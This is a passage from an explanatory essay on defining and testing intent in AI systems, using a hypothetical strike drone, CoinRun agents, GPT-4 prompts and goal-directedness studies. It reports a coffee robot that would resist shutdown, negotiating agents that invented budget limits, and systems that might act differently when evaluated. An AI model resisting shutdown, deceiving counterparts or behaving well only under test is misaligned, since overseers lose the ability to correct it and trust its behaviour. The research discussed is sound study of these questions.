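Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle side effects with a separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness. It starts with how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have. The measure is lower if the alternative would have been more burdensome, so someone who could have saved a life only by giving up his own is not blamed heavily. Aborting was less burdensome than striking, so the drone's degree of blameworthiness for the death is not reduced and stays at 0.95. Whether or not anyone can blame a drone, the same calculation would apply to a commander who faced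 the same choice.

With this measure, no one has to decide whether a probability of 0.95 counts as almost certain. The measure can also use the probability the agent should have assigned instead of the one it did assign, for example when a doctor has not read the warnings about a drug. It could therefore give a high score for a death the agent never foresaw, which makes it closer to a measure of fault in general than of intent.

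### Ward and colleagues' repair

Requiring an intended outcome to be the best possible one can give the wrong answer. Suppose that on one day in ten an accident will level the whole site around the depot, whatever the drone does, an outcome worth 20. On the other nine days a strike will destroy only the depot, which is worth 10 as before. The drone does not know which kind of day it is. Striking is worth `0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 10`, and aborting is worth 2, so it strikes.

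The drone intends to affect the state of the site, because aborting would be worth 11 if the site were going to end up in the same state anyway. The best possible state is the levelled site, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the drone intends to level the site, even though it cannot influence whether that happens. The definition also implies that the drone does not intend to destroy only the depot, although that is why it struck.

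In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found this fault by considering a video recommender that earns utility when its user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the recommender earns even more. Under the older definition, it intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep, although it cannot put him to sleep.

Their repair is to drop the condition about the best outcome and specify the circumstances in which the agent gets the outcome for free. They call each full specification of what chance decides a setting. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which:

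`E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y as under π in settings W]`

| Symbol | In words |
|---|---|
| E | Expected value, the average weighted by probability |
| U | The agent's total utility |
| Y | A set of variables that includes the outcome in question |
| W | The settings in which Y takes the values it would have had under π |

The left side is what the agent expects from π, the policy it chose. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative, π̂, if the results of π were guaranteed. If the right side is at least as large, those results were the agent's reason for choosing π over π̂. Strictly, each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and both Y and these sets must be minimal, meaning that removing any variable or setting would make the inequality fail.

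In the accident example, suppose that on ordinary days only, the depot is destroyed whatever the drone does. Aborting is then worth `0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11` and striking is worth 10, so the inequality holds. Including accident days would change nothing, because the accident will happen anyway, so minimality excludes them. The drone therefore intends to destroy the depot on ordinary days and never intends to level the site.

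### What the theorems rule out

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. An actual cause is, roughly, something without which the outcome would not have happened, though the full definition also covers cases with a backup cause, such as a second person who would have thrown a stone if the first had not. It follows that an agent cannot intentionally cause something it believes would happen whatever it did.

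This definition gives the right result for the sleeping user, but a less convincing one when two killers act together. Suppose two gunmen fire at a man at the same moment, each certain that the other will hit him. Neither believes he can change whether the man dies, so neither intentionally causes the death by this definition. A court would readily find that both intended to kill him. The same difficulty could arise with a group of drones if each drone's software predicted that the others would destroy the target.

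Another theorem applies to diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In such a diagram, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its utility. In the original depot example, a path leads from the strike to the bystander's death, but none leads from his death to the drone's utility, so the drone cannot intend the death, whatever the probabilities.

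Ward and colleagues prove a weaker converse: for every diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome. A diagram can therefore rule out intent but cannot establish it. If engineers made the drone lose utility whenever it killed a civilian, they would create a path from the death to the drone's utility. The drone would be less inclined to kill, but the diagram alone would no longer rule out an intent to kill.

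### When the death is a means

Now suppose there is no bystander, but a guard at the depot can stop an attack while he is alive. The drone can kill the guard and then strike, with a penalty of 2; strike without killing him, which fails and has a penalty of 1; or abort. The depot is still worth 10, and the guard's death has no value in itself.

| Option | Nothing for free | Guard dead anyway | Depot destroyed anyway |
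|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard and strike | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Strike only | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Abort | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The drone kills the guard and strikes, because 8 is the highest number in the first column. It intended the guard's death, because if he were going to die anyway, the drone would do better to strike only, which would be worth 9. It also intended to destroy the depot, because if something else were going to destroy the depot, aborting would be worth 10.

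This matches Bratman's distinction between his two bomber pilots. The drone doesn't aim at either the guard's death or the bystander's for its own sake, but it has to bring about the guard's death to achieve its goal. Ward and colleagues make the same point with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot intends to acquire the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would skip any of these steps that someone else took care of.

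Ashton's clause for means also counts the guard's death as intended, but the word "necessary" causes a problem. Suppose the drone could have waited for the guard to go home, which would have reduced the value of the outcome by 4. His death was then not strictly necessary to destroy the depot, so the clause, read literally, would not count it as intended. The counterfactual definitions do not have this problem. Waiting would be worth 6, so the drone would still kill him, and if he were already dead, it would still prefer only to strike.

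### Redrawing the model

These results depend on which variables the model contains. The drone needs the guard out of action, and it achieves this by killing him. Suppose its engineers use one variable for "the guard is out of action" and another for "the guard is dead", with the second depending on the first. The drone would have no reason to shoot the guard if he were already out of action, so it intends to put him out of action. But if the engineers force only the second variable to be true, the guard is dead and still guarding the depot in the model. The drone would still need to put him out of action, so the definition implies that it does not intend his death.

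Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. In this version, the diverted trolley stops because it hits a man on a side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends to kill him. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable if the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. That is reasonable advice about people, but engineers choose the variables in a hand-built model, so they could stop a drone from counting as intending to kill by giving death its own variable.

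Ward and colleagues require the model to represent the agent's own view of the world. In an old philosophical example they use, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. The rule works well here, but investigators can apply it to a machine only if they can find out what its model is.

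Other choices about the model matter too:

- *Means that guarantee the end.* In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies because she values both good grades and the job that will follow from them. If the good grades were certain, the job would follow, and she would stop studying. So the grades form a minimal set alone, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. Adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment fixes this. Ward and colleagues keep the same rule about minimal sets of variables, so their definition has the same problem.
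- *Chance.* In the original depot example, suppose the only two settings are that the blast would or would not reach the bystander. If the drone got the destruction for free only when the blast would reach him, aborting would be worth 9.5, which is already more than 9. Minimality then removes the other setting, and Ward and colleagues' definition implies that the drone intends to destroy the depot only when the bystander would die. Dividing chance into a hundred equally likely settings solves the problem, because any ninety of them are enough and each setting belongs to some group of ninety.
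- *Repetition.* If each strike has a 1 per cent chance of killing a bystander, no single strike makes a death almost certain. But over 500 independent strikes, the chance of at least one death is more than 99 per cent. An army that plans all 500 might obliquely intend that somebody will die, although no individual drone does.

### Choosing the alternatives

The definitions compare what the agent did with a reference set of things it could have done instead. The first depot example has only one alternative, but the guard example has two, aborting or using a plan that skips the killing. If the set includes only aborting, the guard's death no longer counts as intended, because aborting would be worth 0 even if he were already dead.

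Comparing an action with every alternative can still give an implausible result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally, at 1 each. He can fund a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund another with 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Either programme has an overhead of 1, so he picks the first, which is worth 8. If he were going to get its 5 schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would choose it instead, so the schools alone form a minimal set. The clinics alone do not pass the test, so the definition implies that he intends to support schools but not clinics. Comparing his choice only with doing nothing gives the more sensible answer that he intends to support both.

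So the philanthropist's case works best when doing nothing is the only alternative, while the guard's case needs another one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to whoever builds the model, and suggest including options that are appropriate from different viewpoints, such as the default action or the morally best one. Checking minimality separately for each alternative, which is one way to read Ward and colleagues' definition, may avoid the conflict. The philanthropist would then intend both schools and clinics relative to doing nothing, and the drone would intend the guard's death relative to striking only.

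A more serious problem is that the alternative may not exist. Suppose the drone's software has only two commands, "abort" and "attack", and "attack" always shoots the guard before firing at the depot. The drone cannot attack the depot without shooting the guard, so it does not intend the guard's death by either counterfactual definition. Engineers could create this situation accidentally by combining two steps into one command. An investigator would have to consider what the drone would have done with finer control over its actions, or look at the intentions of whoever wrote the command.

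### Finding the utility

Applying either counterfactual definition requires knowing the agent's utility. Ashton calls this a strong assumption, since real agents may not maximise anything and their preferences may be unknown. The definitions can also require utilities for situations that make little sense, such as an insurance company paying for an aircraft that never exploded. Ward and colleagues offer a separate definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility and is based on how its behaviour changes when someone alters the environment.

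The objective that engineers give a system does not always show what the system intends. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing legal responsibility, treats an AI system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for a guilty state of mind. It regards the system's objective function, the mathematical statement of what it optimises, as direct evidence of purpose, which courts could use to infer what the developer and deployer had in mind. But the objective in the guard example includes only the depot and the costs. Someone who read it without working out the drone's options would not learn that the drone intended to kill anyone.

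*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but assesses intent at the level of design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This makes the definition easier to apply, but it replaces the system's reason for choosing a policy with the designer's reason for building the system in a certain way. Autonomous weapons are a hard case because these two reasons can differ.

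"Model-free" learners, which learn by trial and error and never predict the results of their actions, present a further difficulty. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a simpler definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, under which a person intends a result if he wants it, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A reward for the result might count as wanting it. Training also makes an action more likely if it tends to produce the result, which might stand in for the belief. The paper acknowledges that this may stretch belief too far, because the learner has no model for predicting whether the result is possible.

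This work has not produced an agreed definition of intent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that develops its own method for finding evidence of intention in an agent's policy, describes consensus on a formal definition as an open problem. It also reports that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, who wrote a standard textbook on multi-agent systems, called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

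### The Knobe effect

The definitions so far use only probabilities, causes and the agent's own preferences, but ordinary judgements of intent apparently depend on whether an outcome is good or bad. In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a New York park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. In one version, the chairman is told that the programme will also harm the environment, and says he does not care. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers, and 82 per cent of people said that he harmed it intentionally. In the other version, the programme helps the environment and he is equally indifferent, but only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally.

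The drone's case is much like the chairman's. Suppose that instead of killing a bystander, the blast would free a prisoner from a nearby cell, with the same probability of 0.95. Every number in the calculation would be the same. Both counterfactual definitions imply that the drone intends neither the death nor the release, and Ashton's clause for oblique intent also treats the two alike, whatever the value of C. If people judge the drone as they judged the chairman, many will say that it killed the bystander intentionally but did not free the prisoner intentionally. That is a problem for Ward and colleagues' claim that their definition captures the common-sense concept.

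People's desire to blame the chairman may distort their judgement of what he intended. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* mentions the effect as a bias in the ordinary concept of intent. If it is a bias, a definition that ignores it may be fairer than a jury. The asymmetry also rarely matters in criminal courts, because nobody is prosecuted for accidentally helping someone.

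But English judges usually leave the meaning of intent to jurors, who use the ordinary concept. If that concept depends partly on whether the outcome was bad, no definition based only on probabilities and preferences will reliably predict what jurors would find. A programmer who wanted to match their judgements would have to specify which outcomes are bad. For a weapon, that would mean deciding whose deaths count as harms, and the two sides in a war are unlikely to agree.

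## Testing for intent from behaviour

The counterfactual definitions require investigators to know what a machine values, and nobody knows this for most current AI systems. But investigators can rerun software as often as they like in slightly different circumstances and see how its behaviour changes, which a court cannot do with a defendant.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues base their behavioural definition of intent on this idea. An investigator picks an outcome that the agent brought about, guarantees that it will happen whatever the agent does, and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, the agent intended the outcome.

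Suppose the drone in the depot example belongs to an enemy and nobody knows its utility function. If it aborts when something else is certain to destroy the depot, but still strikes when the bystander is certain to die anyway, an investigator can still conclude that it intended only to destroy the depot.

Ward and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, this test agrees with their subjective definition, which uses the agent's own utility. The agent must be "robustly optimal", meaning it picks the best policy in every altered version of the situation. It must also keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

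In the proof, guaranteeing the depot's destruction leaves the value of striking at 9, because a strike would have destroyed it anyway. If an optimal drone then switches to aborting, aborting must be worth at least 9 once the destruction is guaranteed, which is what the subjective definition requires. The other condition deals with ties. If striking carried no penalty, both options would be worth 10 once the destruction was guaranteed. The subjective definition would still count the destruction as intended, but a drone that picked at random between equal options might strike anyway, in which case the investigator would see no change.

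The test assumes that the agent is robustly optimal, which real systems are not. A drone that could not recognise a ruined depot would bomb the ruins, and the test would imply that it had never intended to destroy the depot. The test also assumes that the investigator and the agent have the same model of the situation.

Even so, it could help with the problem of closeness, where the answer depended on whether engineers gave "dead" and "out of action" separate variables. An investigator could take the software from the drone that killed the farmer and, in a simulator, show it the same man already lying dead. If it holds its fire, the investigator could then show him lying down unhurt. If it holds its fire again, the drone was apparently shooting to get him off his feet, with killing him as the means.

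### A video game and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the test to two kinds of system in 2024. One was a set of agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and collect a coin, which is normally at the far right. Agents that had only ever seen the coin there learned to run to the end of the level, and when the researchers put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it kept running. Since having the coin made no difference to what the agent did, Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many different places no longer headed for the end when given a coin at the start, so by the same test they did intend to get it.

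This result supports the test, because the game's purpose was the same in both cases and would not have revealed the difference. It is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the full definition requires checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible. The experiment rules out only that the coin alone was a sufficient reason for running to the right.

The other system was GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023 that newer models have since surpassed. With GPT-4, the researchers could guarantee an outcome only by adding a sentence to the prompt.

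| Case | Original reply | Added information | New reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help and do not self-treat | An ambulance is already on the way | Yes, chew an aspirin | Intended the user to get medical help |
| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | The user suggests a banana | Agrees | Intended the user to say "banana" |
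| The same goal | The same hints | The user suggests an apple | Goes on hinting at a yellow fruit | Did not intend the user to say "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | Translates them | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses | Intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

In a variant of the banana case, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana", so the test also detected a means to an end.

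The last verdict in the table is doubtful, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have registered that the French text was about C-4 until the user said so. If so, it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives, just as the nervous driver did not intend to kill his uncle. Or it may have registered this from the start, and the explicit mention of C-4 led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. In that case, they accept that it may have intended to teach the user.

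The experiment is confounded because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named an explosive. A better experiment would separate the two, using "I already know everything in this text" in one prompt and only "this text is about C-4" in another. If GPT-4 refused only the second, the user's knowledge was never its reason for translating. The ambulance case has a milder version of the same problem, since an ambulance on its way suggests that somebody at the emergency service has already heard about the symptoms. Ward and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a change of policy, since the system's wording varies with small changes to the prompt, and they counted any difference in meaning.

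### The intention quotient

After an accident, an investigator may have a recording of it and a copy of the software, but not know which outcomes to guarantee. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) starts from the harm and measures how close the agent came to doing everything possible to cause it. Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, develops the same method.

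They model the situation as a Markov decision process, which is a list of possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A program then works out three probabilities of reaching the harmful state: under the agent's own policy, under the policy most likely to cause the harm, and under the one least likely to. The intention quotient is:

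`ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)`

A quotient of 1 means no policy would have made the harm more likely, and 0 means none would have made it less likely. The denominator, `P_max − P_min`, is called the scope of agency. If a car is already skidding and will hit someone whatever it does, the scope is close to 0 and the investigator can learn very little from the quotient. For a sequence of events, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

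In the paper's case study, a car hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk. A parked truck had blocked the car's view, and the road was slippery. The model has about 120,000 states. The researchers compared the car only with policies that keep moving when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that never moves would never hit anyone. They chose to treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, in both cases only if the average scope was at least 0.5.

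The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18 because ice and a blocked view had left it little choice. The researchers therefore generated counterfactual versions of the accident, with a more or less slippery road, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck. Adding five of these raised the scope to 0.33. With 20, the scope was 0.50 and the quotient was 0.84. The method therefore produced evidence that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally.

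They also compared this car's policy with two others in the same accident:

| Policy | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original car) | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The three policies were almost impossible to tell apart in the original accident, so the findings depended mostly on the extra scenarios. The procedure keeps adding scenarios until it reaches a finding or a set limit, and for the first car it stopped when the scope had only just reached the threshold. A court would want to know who chose the thresholds and the range of scenarios, and whether they did so before seeing the results.

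### Side effects and clumsy killers

The quotient alone does not distinguish a means from a reliable side effect. In the depot example, the highest achievable probability of the bystander's death is 0.95, by striking, and the lowest is 0, by aborting. The drone strikes, so its quotient for his death, which is a side effect, is 1. In the version with a guard, the drone kills the guard as a means of reaching the depot, and its quotient for his death is also 1. The formula includes only the probability of each death, so it cannot show whether the death served a purpose.

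Counterfactual scenarios can help if they separate the harm from the agent's goal. Suppose the bystander is a mile from the depot and the drone could fly over and shoot him. If the drone's only goal is the depot, it will ignore him and its quotient for his death will fall to 0, but if its goal is to kill him, it will go after him. However, the paper's automatic methods keep only sequences of events that end in the harm and vary details such as the state of the road, so an expert would probably have to add the distant bystander by hand.

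A guilty person can also have a low quotient. In the earlier example, Peter smeared peanut oil on his enemy's toothbrush, hoping she was allergic. If this had a 5 per cent chance of killing her, and he could almost certainly have killed her with a knife, his quotient is about 0.05, which counts as evidence that he was not trying to kill her. If the investigator compares the peanut oil only with doing nothing, Peter's quotient is 1. As with the counterfactual definitions, the result depends heavily on the choice of alternatives.

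Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only that their method finds incomplete evidence of intent, mainly because it leaves out what the agent believed. A car with a broken camera might drive at a pedestrian as steadily as a car that was aiming at him, and could get the same score, even though the first car's problem is a defect that a new camera would fix. The method also needs an accurate model of everything relevant to the accident. If the agent is a neural network, somebody first has to translate its behaviour into a policy within that model.

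### Persistence and bluffing

Courts often infer purpose from persistence. Someone who tries a locked door, then a window, then the skylight probably wants to get in. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments in 2026 to test whether AI agents behave in ways that would support the same inference about a person.

In one experiment, an agent had to build a small web server that checks users' credentials. Over 50 trials, the test environment disrupted its work with missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings, in varying order and severity. The agent almost never simply repeated a failed command. It tried other approaches, often referring to earlier failures. Sometimes it gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small repairs would not work, so it started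 again with different tools or even a different programming language.

The agent never changed its goal in the 50 trials, but the design made this result fairly likely. The agent had been told what to build, and the failures made that goal harder to reach without giving it a reason to pursue a different one. Fifty trials are also too few to rule out occasional changes. If agents changed their goal in one trial out of 20 on average, 50 trials would still show no changes about 8 per cent of the time.

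The other experiment consisted of 100 negotiations over a software licence. Gervais and Nay told one agent to minimise cost, keep its options open and obtain the source code, and told the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither agent was given a script or told to bluff. They always reached agreement, usually in under half the permitted rounds. They also misrepresented their positions, for example by inventing budget ceilings and claiming cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

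A person who invented a budget ceiling would almost certainly intend to deceive. A language model may instead have added one as a detail of the role it was playing, because it learned from human text in which buyers have budgets. Ward and colleagues' test could help distinguish these explanations. If the buyer's agent stops mentioning a ceiling once the seller has irrevocably accepted its lowest price, the agent probably mentioned it to bring the price down. Gervais and Nay's legal argument does not depend on which explanation is right.

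They acknowledge that the experiments took place in controlled settings and do not represent all AI systems. Another limit is that, with little human steering, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation of whether other AI agents had kept to their goals.

### A score from 0 to 4

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to combine several signs of intent into one number. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

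- *Purpose*: its behaviour serves a stable objective.
- *Foresight*: it anticipates the later consequences of what it does.
- *Volition*: it starts things without a prompt.
- *Temporal commitment*: it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- *Coherence*: its steps and explanations fit together as means and ends.

The overall score is the average. A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari call these thresholds provisional and want supervision to increase with the level. They give a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer a score of about 3.0, and suggest requiring the lawyer to approve the key clauses of each contract.

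Nobody has validated the test. Chiappetta and Mahari describe it as a proposal and say that the tasks still need to be developed for each field, that human scorers may disagree, and that a system might behave differently during evaluation.

The average is also a strange measure of anything like legal intent. A system with full marks on four dimensions and 0 for foresight would score 3.2 and reach level 3, even though it could not foresee any deaths. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores when deciding which abilities to restrict, which seems a better use of them. Either way, the test describes a system's general tendencies, so a drone would get the same score whether it had killed the farmer on purpose or by accident.

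### Goal-directedness in language models

Other researchers avoid the word "intent" and measure goal-directedness, roughly how far a system's behaviour serves a particular goal. A difficulty is that a system can fail because it is not trying or because it is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities:

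`GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)`

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the model's predicted result if it made full use of its abilities. The formula resembles the intention quotient, but its upper limit is the best result this particular model could achieve, so a model does not score lower for being bad at the task.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are unreliable, so it should take several. The researchers first test how accurately the model can judge a block's height when that is its only task, then use its errors to predict how tall a tower it could build. If random pairs of blocks averaged 15 centimetres, the predicted height was 17, and the model built towers of 16, its score would be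 0.5.

Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked similarly from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

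Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly, by collapsing a tower of blocks and seeing whether the model would rebuild it. For another metric, they counted how often a model measured the same block. A high count could mean either diligence or a fault, because the weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop, repeating the same command. All of these tests concern a goal the researchers put in the prompt, but a model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing a different goal acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short.

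In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate simple grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, as one would expect if it was responding to the goal's location and not to some quirk of the layout. In one maze, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs.

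This is close to Ward and colleagues' test, except that the researchers made the means unnecessary instead of guaranteeing it. In most runs the model dropped the detour once the key had no use, so the key was mainly a means of getting through the door. It still made the detour in the other 17 per cent, which is harder to explain. In the maze with no door, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves were towards the key, and when two equally short paths led to the goal, it collected a useless key on one of them in 67 per cent of runs. This is consistent with a weak goal of collecting keys, but the model may instead have learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with harmful goals might behave well during a test because doing so served those goals, and they conclude that behavioural tests need to be combined with examining the model's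 internal workings.

### Thermostats

A thermostat set to 20 degrees also persists. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer, and it never drifts towards some other temperature. It does well on most of the measures in this section:

| Measure | The thermostat's result |
|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues' behavioural test | If another heater keeps the room at 20 degrees, it leaves the heating off, so it intended to warm the room |
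| Intention quotient | Close to 1, because hardly any policy would make the room more likely to reach 20 degrees |
| Gervais and Nay's measure of goal drift | 0 |
| Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness | 1, because it makes full use of its only ability |

Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition of intent covers a very broad range of systems. They say the definition fits better when a system can be modelled more accurately as a rational agent, which makes intent a matter of degree.

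*The structure of intentional action* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2026) proposes five measures of how intentional an agent's behaviour is, intended to separate a thermostat from a person. All five are calculated from records of the agent's actions and surroundings. One is how uncertain an observer would still be about the agent's next action after learning everything that has just happened around it. For a thermostat this is 0 bits, because the temperature determines what it will do. Another measures resistance to distraction. Suppose 80 per cent of commuters walk straight to work, but only 50 per cent do so when there is a $20 bill on the pavement. A commuter who walks past the bill scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. The other three measure how far past actions influence the next one, how loosely the agent's actions are tied to outside events, and how complex a pattern of events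 it responds to.

Pandžić and colleagues point out that no single measure is enough, because someone who chose every action by throwing a die would be highly unpredictable without intending any particular action. Conversely, a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position would score 0 bits for uncertainty, like the thermostat, even if it had worked out the next 20 moves. The five measures are so far a proposal, and their value will depend on whether they give sensible results together.

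More simply, the thermostat and Gervais and Nay's agent differ in how many things each can do when its usual method fails. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, whereas the agent rewrote its program in another language. Persisting through many different methods is good evidence that the result itself guides what a system does, but repeating one fixed response shows only that the system has that response.

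It is much weaker evidence about what exactly that result is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe a mouse heading for a piece of cheese in a maze. The mouse would take the same route whether it wanted that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the measurement always depends on how the researcher has described the goal. That seems too strong, since a researcher can swap the cheese for bread and see what the mouse does. But such experiments can only help us choose between descriptions that somebody has thought of.

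The same is true of a drone that follows the farmer behind a barn, loses him, circles round and finds him again. It was certainly pursuing him in some sense, but its target may have been an armed soldier, anyone holding a long metal object, or any warm shape that moved away from it. An investigator could rerun the chase in a simulator, first with a rake in place of the pipe and then with a man who stands still, and would learn a little more from each run about what the software was pursuing.

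## Looking for intent inside a trained system

A simulator can show what the drone's software responds to, but investigators who have a copy of the software can also open it. Unlike the defendant in *Moloney*, algorithms "can be peered into", as Ashton puts it. If a system learned its behaviour from data, there are up to four things to read:

- *The training objective*: the reward or loss (a penalty for errors) that the developers used to score the system as it learned. This is in the developers' files and usually not in the drone.
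- *The weights*: the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted, which determine how the system turns an input into an action.
- *The activations*: the numbers the network computes from one particular input, such as a frame of video. They are the closest thing to a record of a single decision.
- *Written reasoning*: the text that some language models produce before they answer. A drone that runs only an image classifier has none.

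Nobody labels the weights or the activations, so researchers have to work out what they represent and whether they affect what the system does.

### The objective and the learned aim

Training changes the weights in whatever way improves the score on the training examples. If two aims would lead to the same actions in all of those examples, they get the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are a similar case.

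Suppose the drone's developers rewarded it for hitting men with rifles, in a simulator where nobody carried a pipe. Software that attacks riflemen and software that attacks anyone holding a long object would get the same score. That objective would give a court good evidence of what the developers were trying to produce, which matters for their liability, but much weaker evidence of what the drone was pursuing when it killed the farmer.

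### Values without predictions

A model-free learner may store nothing except a value for each action in each situation. Suppose that during training, striking a person with a long object earned 10 in 80 per cent of cases and −5 in the rest. After each strike, the program moves its stored value slightly towards the reward it received:

`new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)`

Here α is a small number such as 0.01. After thousands of strikes, the value settles near `0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7`. (If the action leads to further choices, the program adds the value of the best next action to the reward.) If circling has a value of 1, the drone strikes.

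The 7 doesn't indicate that anyone dies, because the program would have stored the same number if it had received exactly 7 every time it knocked over a cardboard target.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, which Ashton co-wrote, argues that a model-free agent can still have intent of a fast, habitual kind. It borrows a distinction from psychology between quick, automatic System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking, though it warns that psychologists dispute this division. People do many things intentionally out of habit. A driver turns into his own street on purpose, without weighing up the alternatives. A model-free agent similarly recognises a situation and repeats what worked before.

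The paper also suggests testing for aims by checking for something like disappointment. The legal philosopher Duff proposed that people intend the effects without which they would consider the action a failure. Some model-free agents keep a running estimate of future reward, so an investigator could simulate a missile landing harmlessly and see whether the estimate drops when the man walks away. If it does, hitting him was probably part of what counted as success.

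One objection is that the driver knows where the turn leads. Markus Schlosser, a philosopher the paper relies on, holds that a habitual act is intentional only if the agent consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, even if long ago. The drone never formed such an intention. It also fails Ashton's own definition of direct intent, which requires the agent to estimate that its action can cause the result.

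The paper accepts that its position seems contradictory, and suggests that model-free agents may have intent only when considered together with their training environment. But then the information that missiles kill people is in the simulator, which the developers wrote. The paper makes a reasonable case that such a drone has an aim, but not that it has foresight.

### Foresight that nobody programmed

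"Model-free" describes how a system was trained, and a large network trained this way may still learn to predict consequences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports this in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

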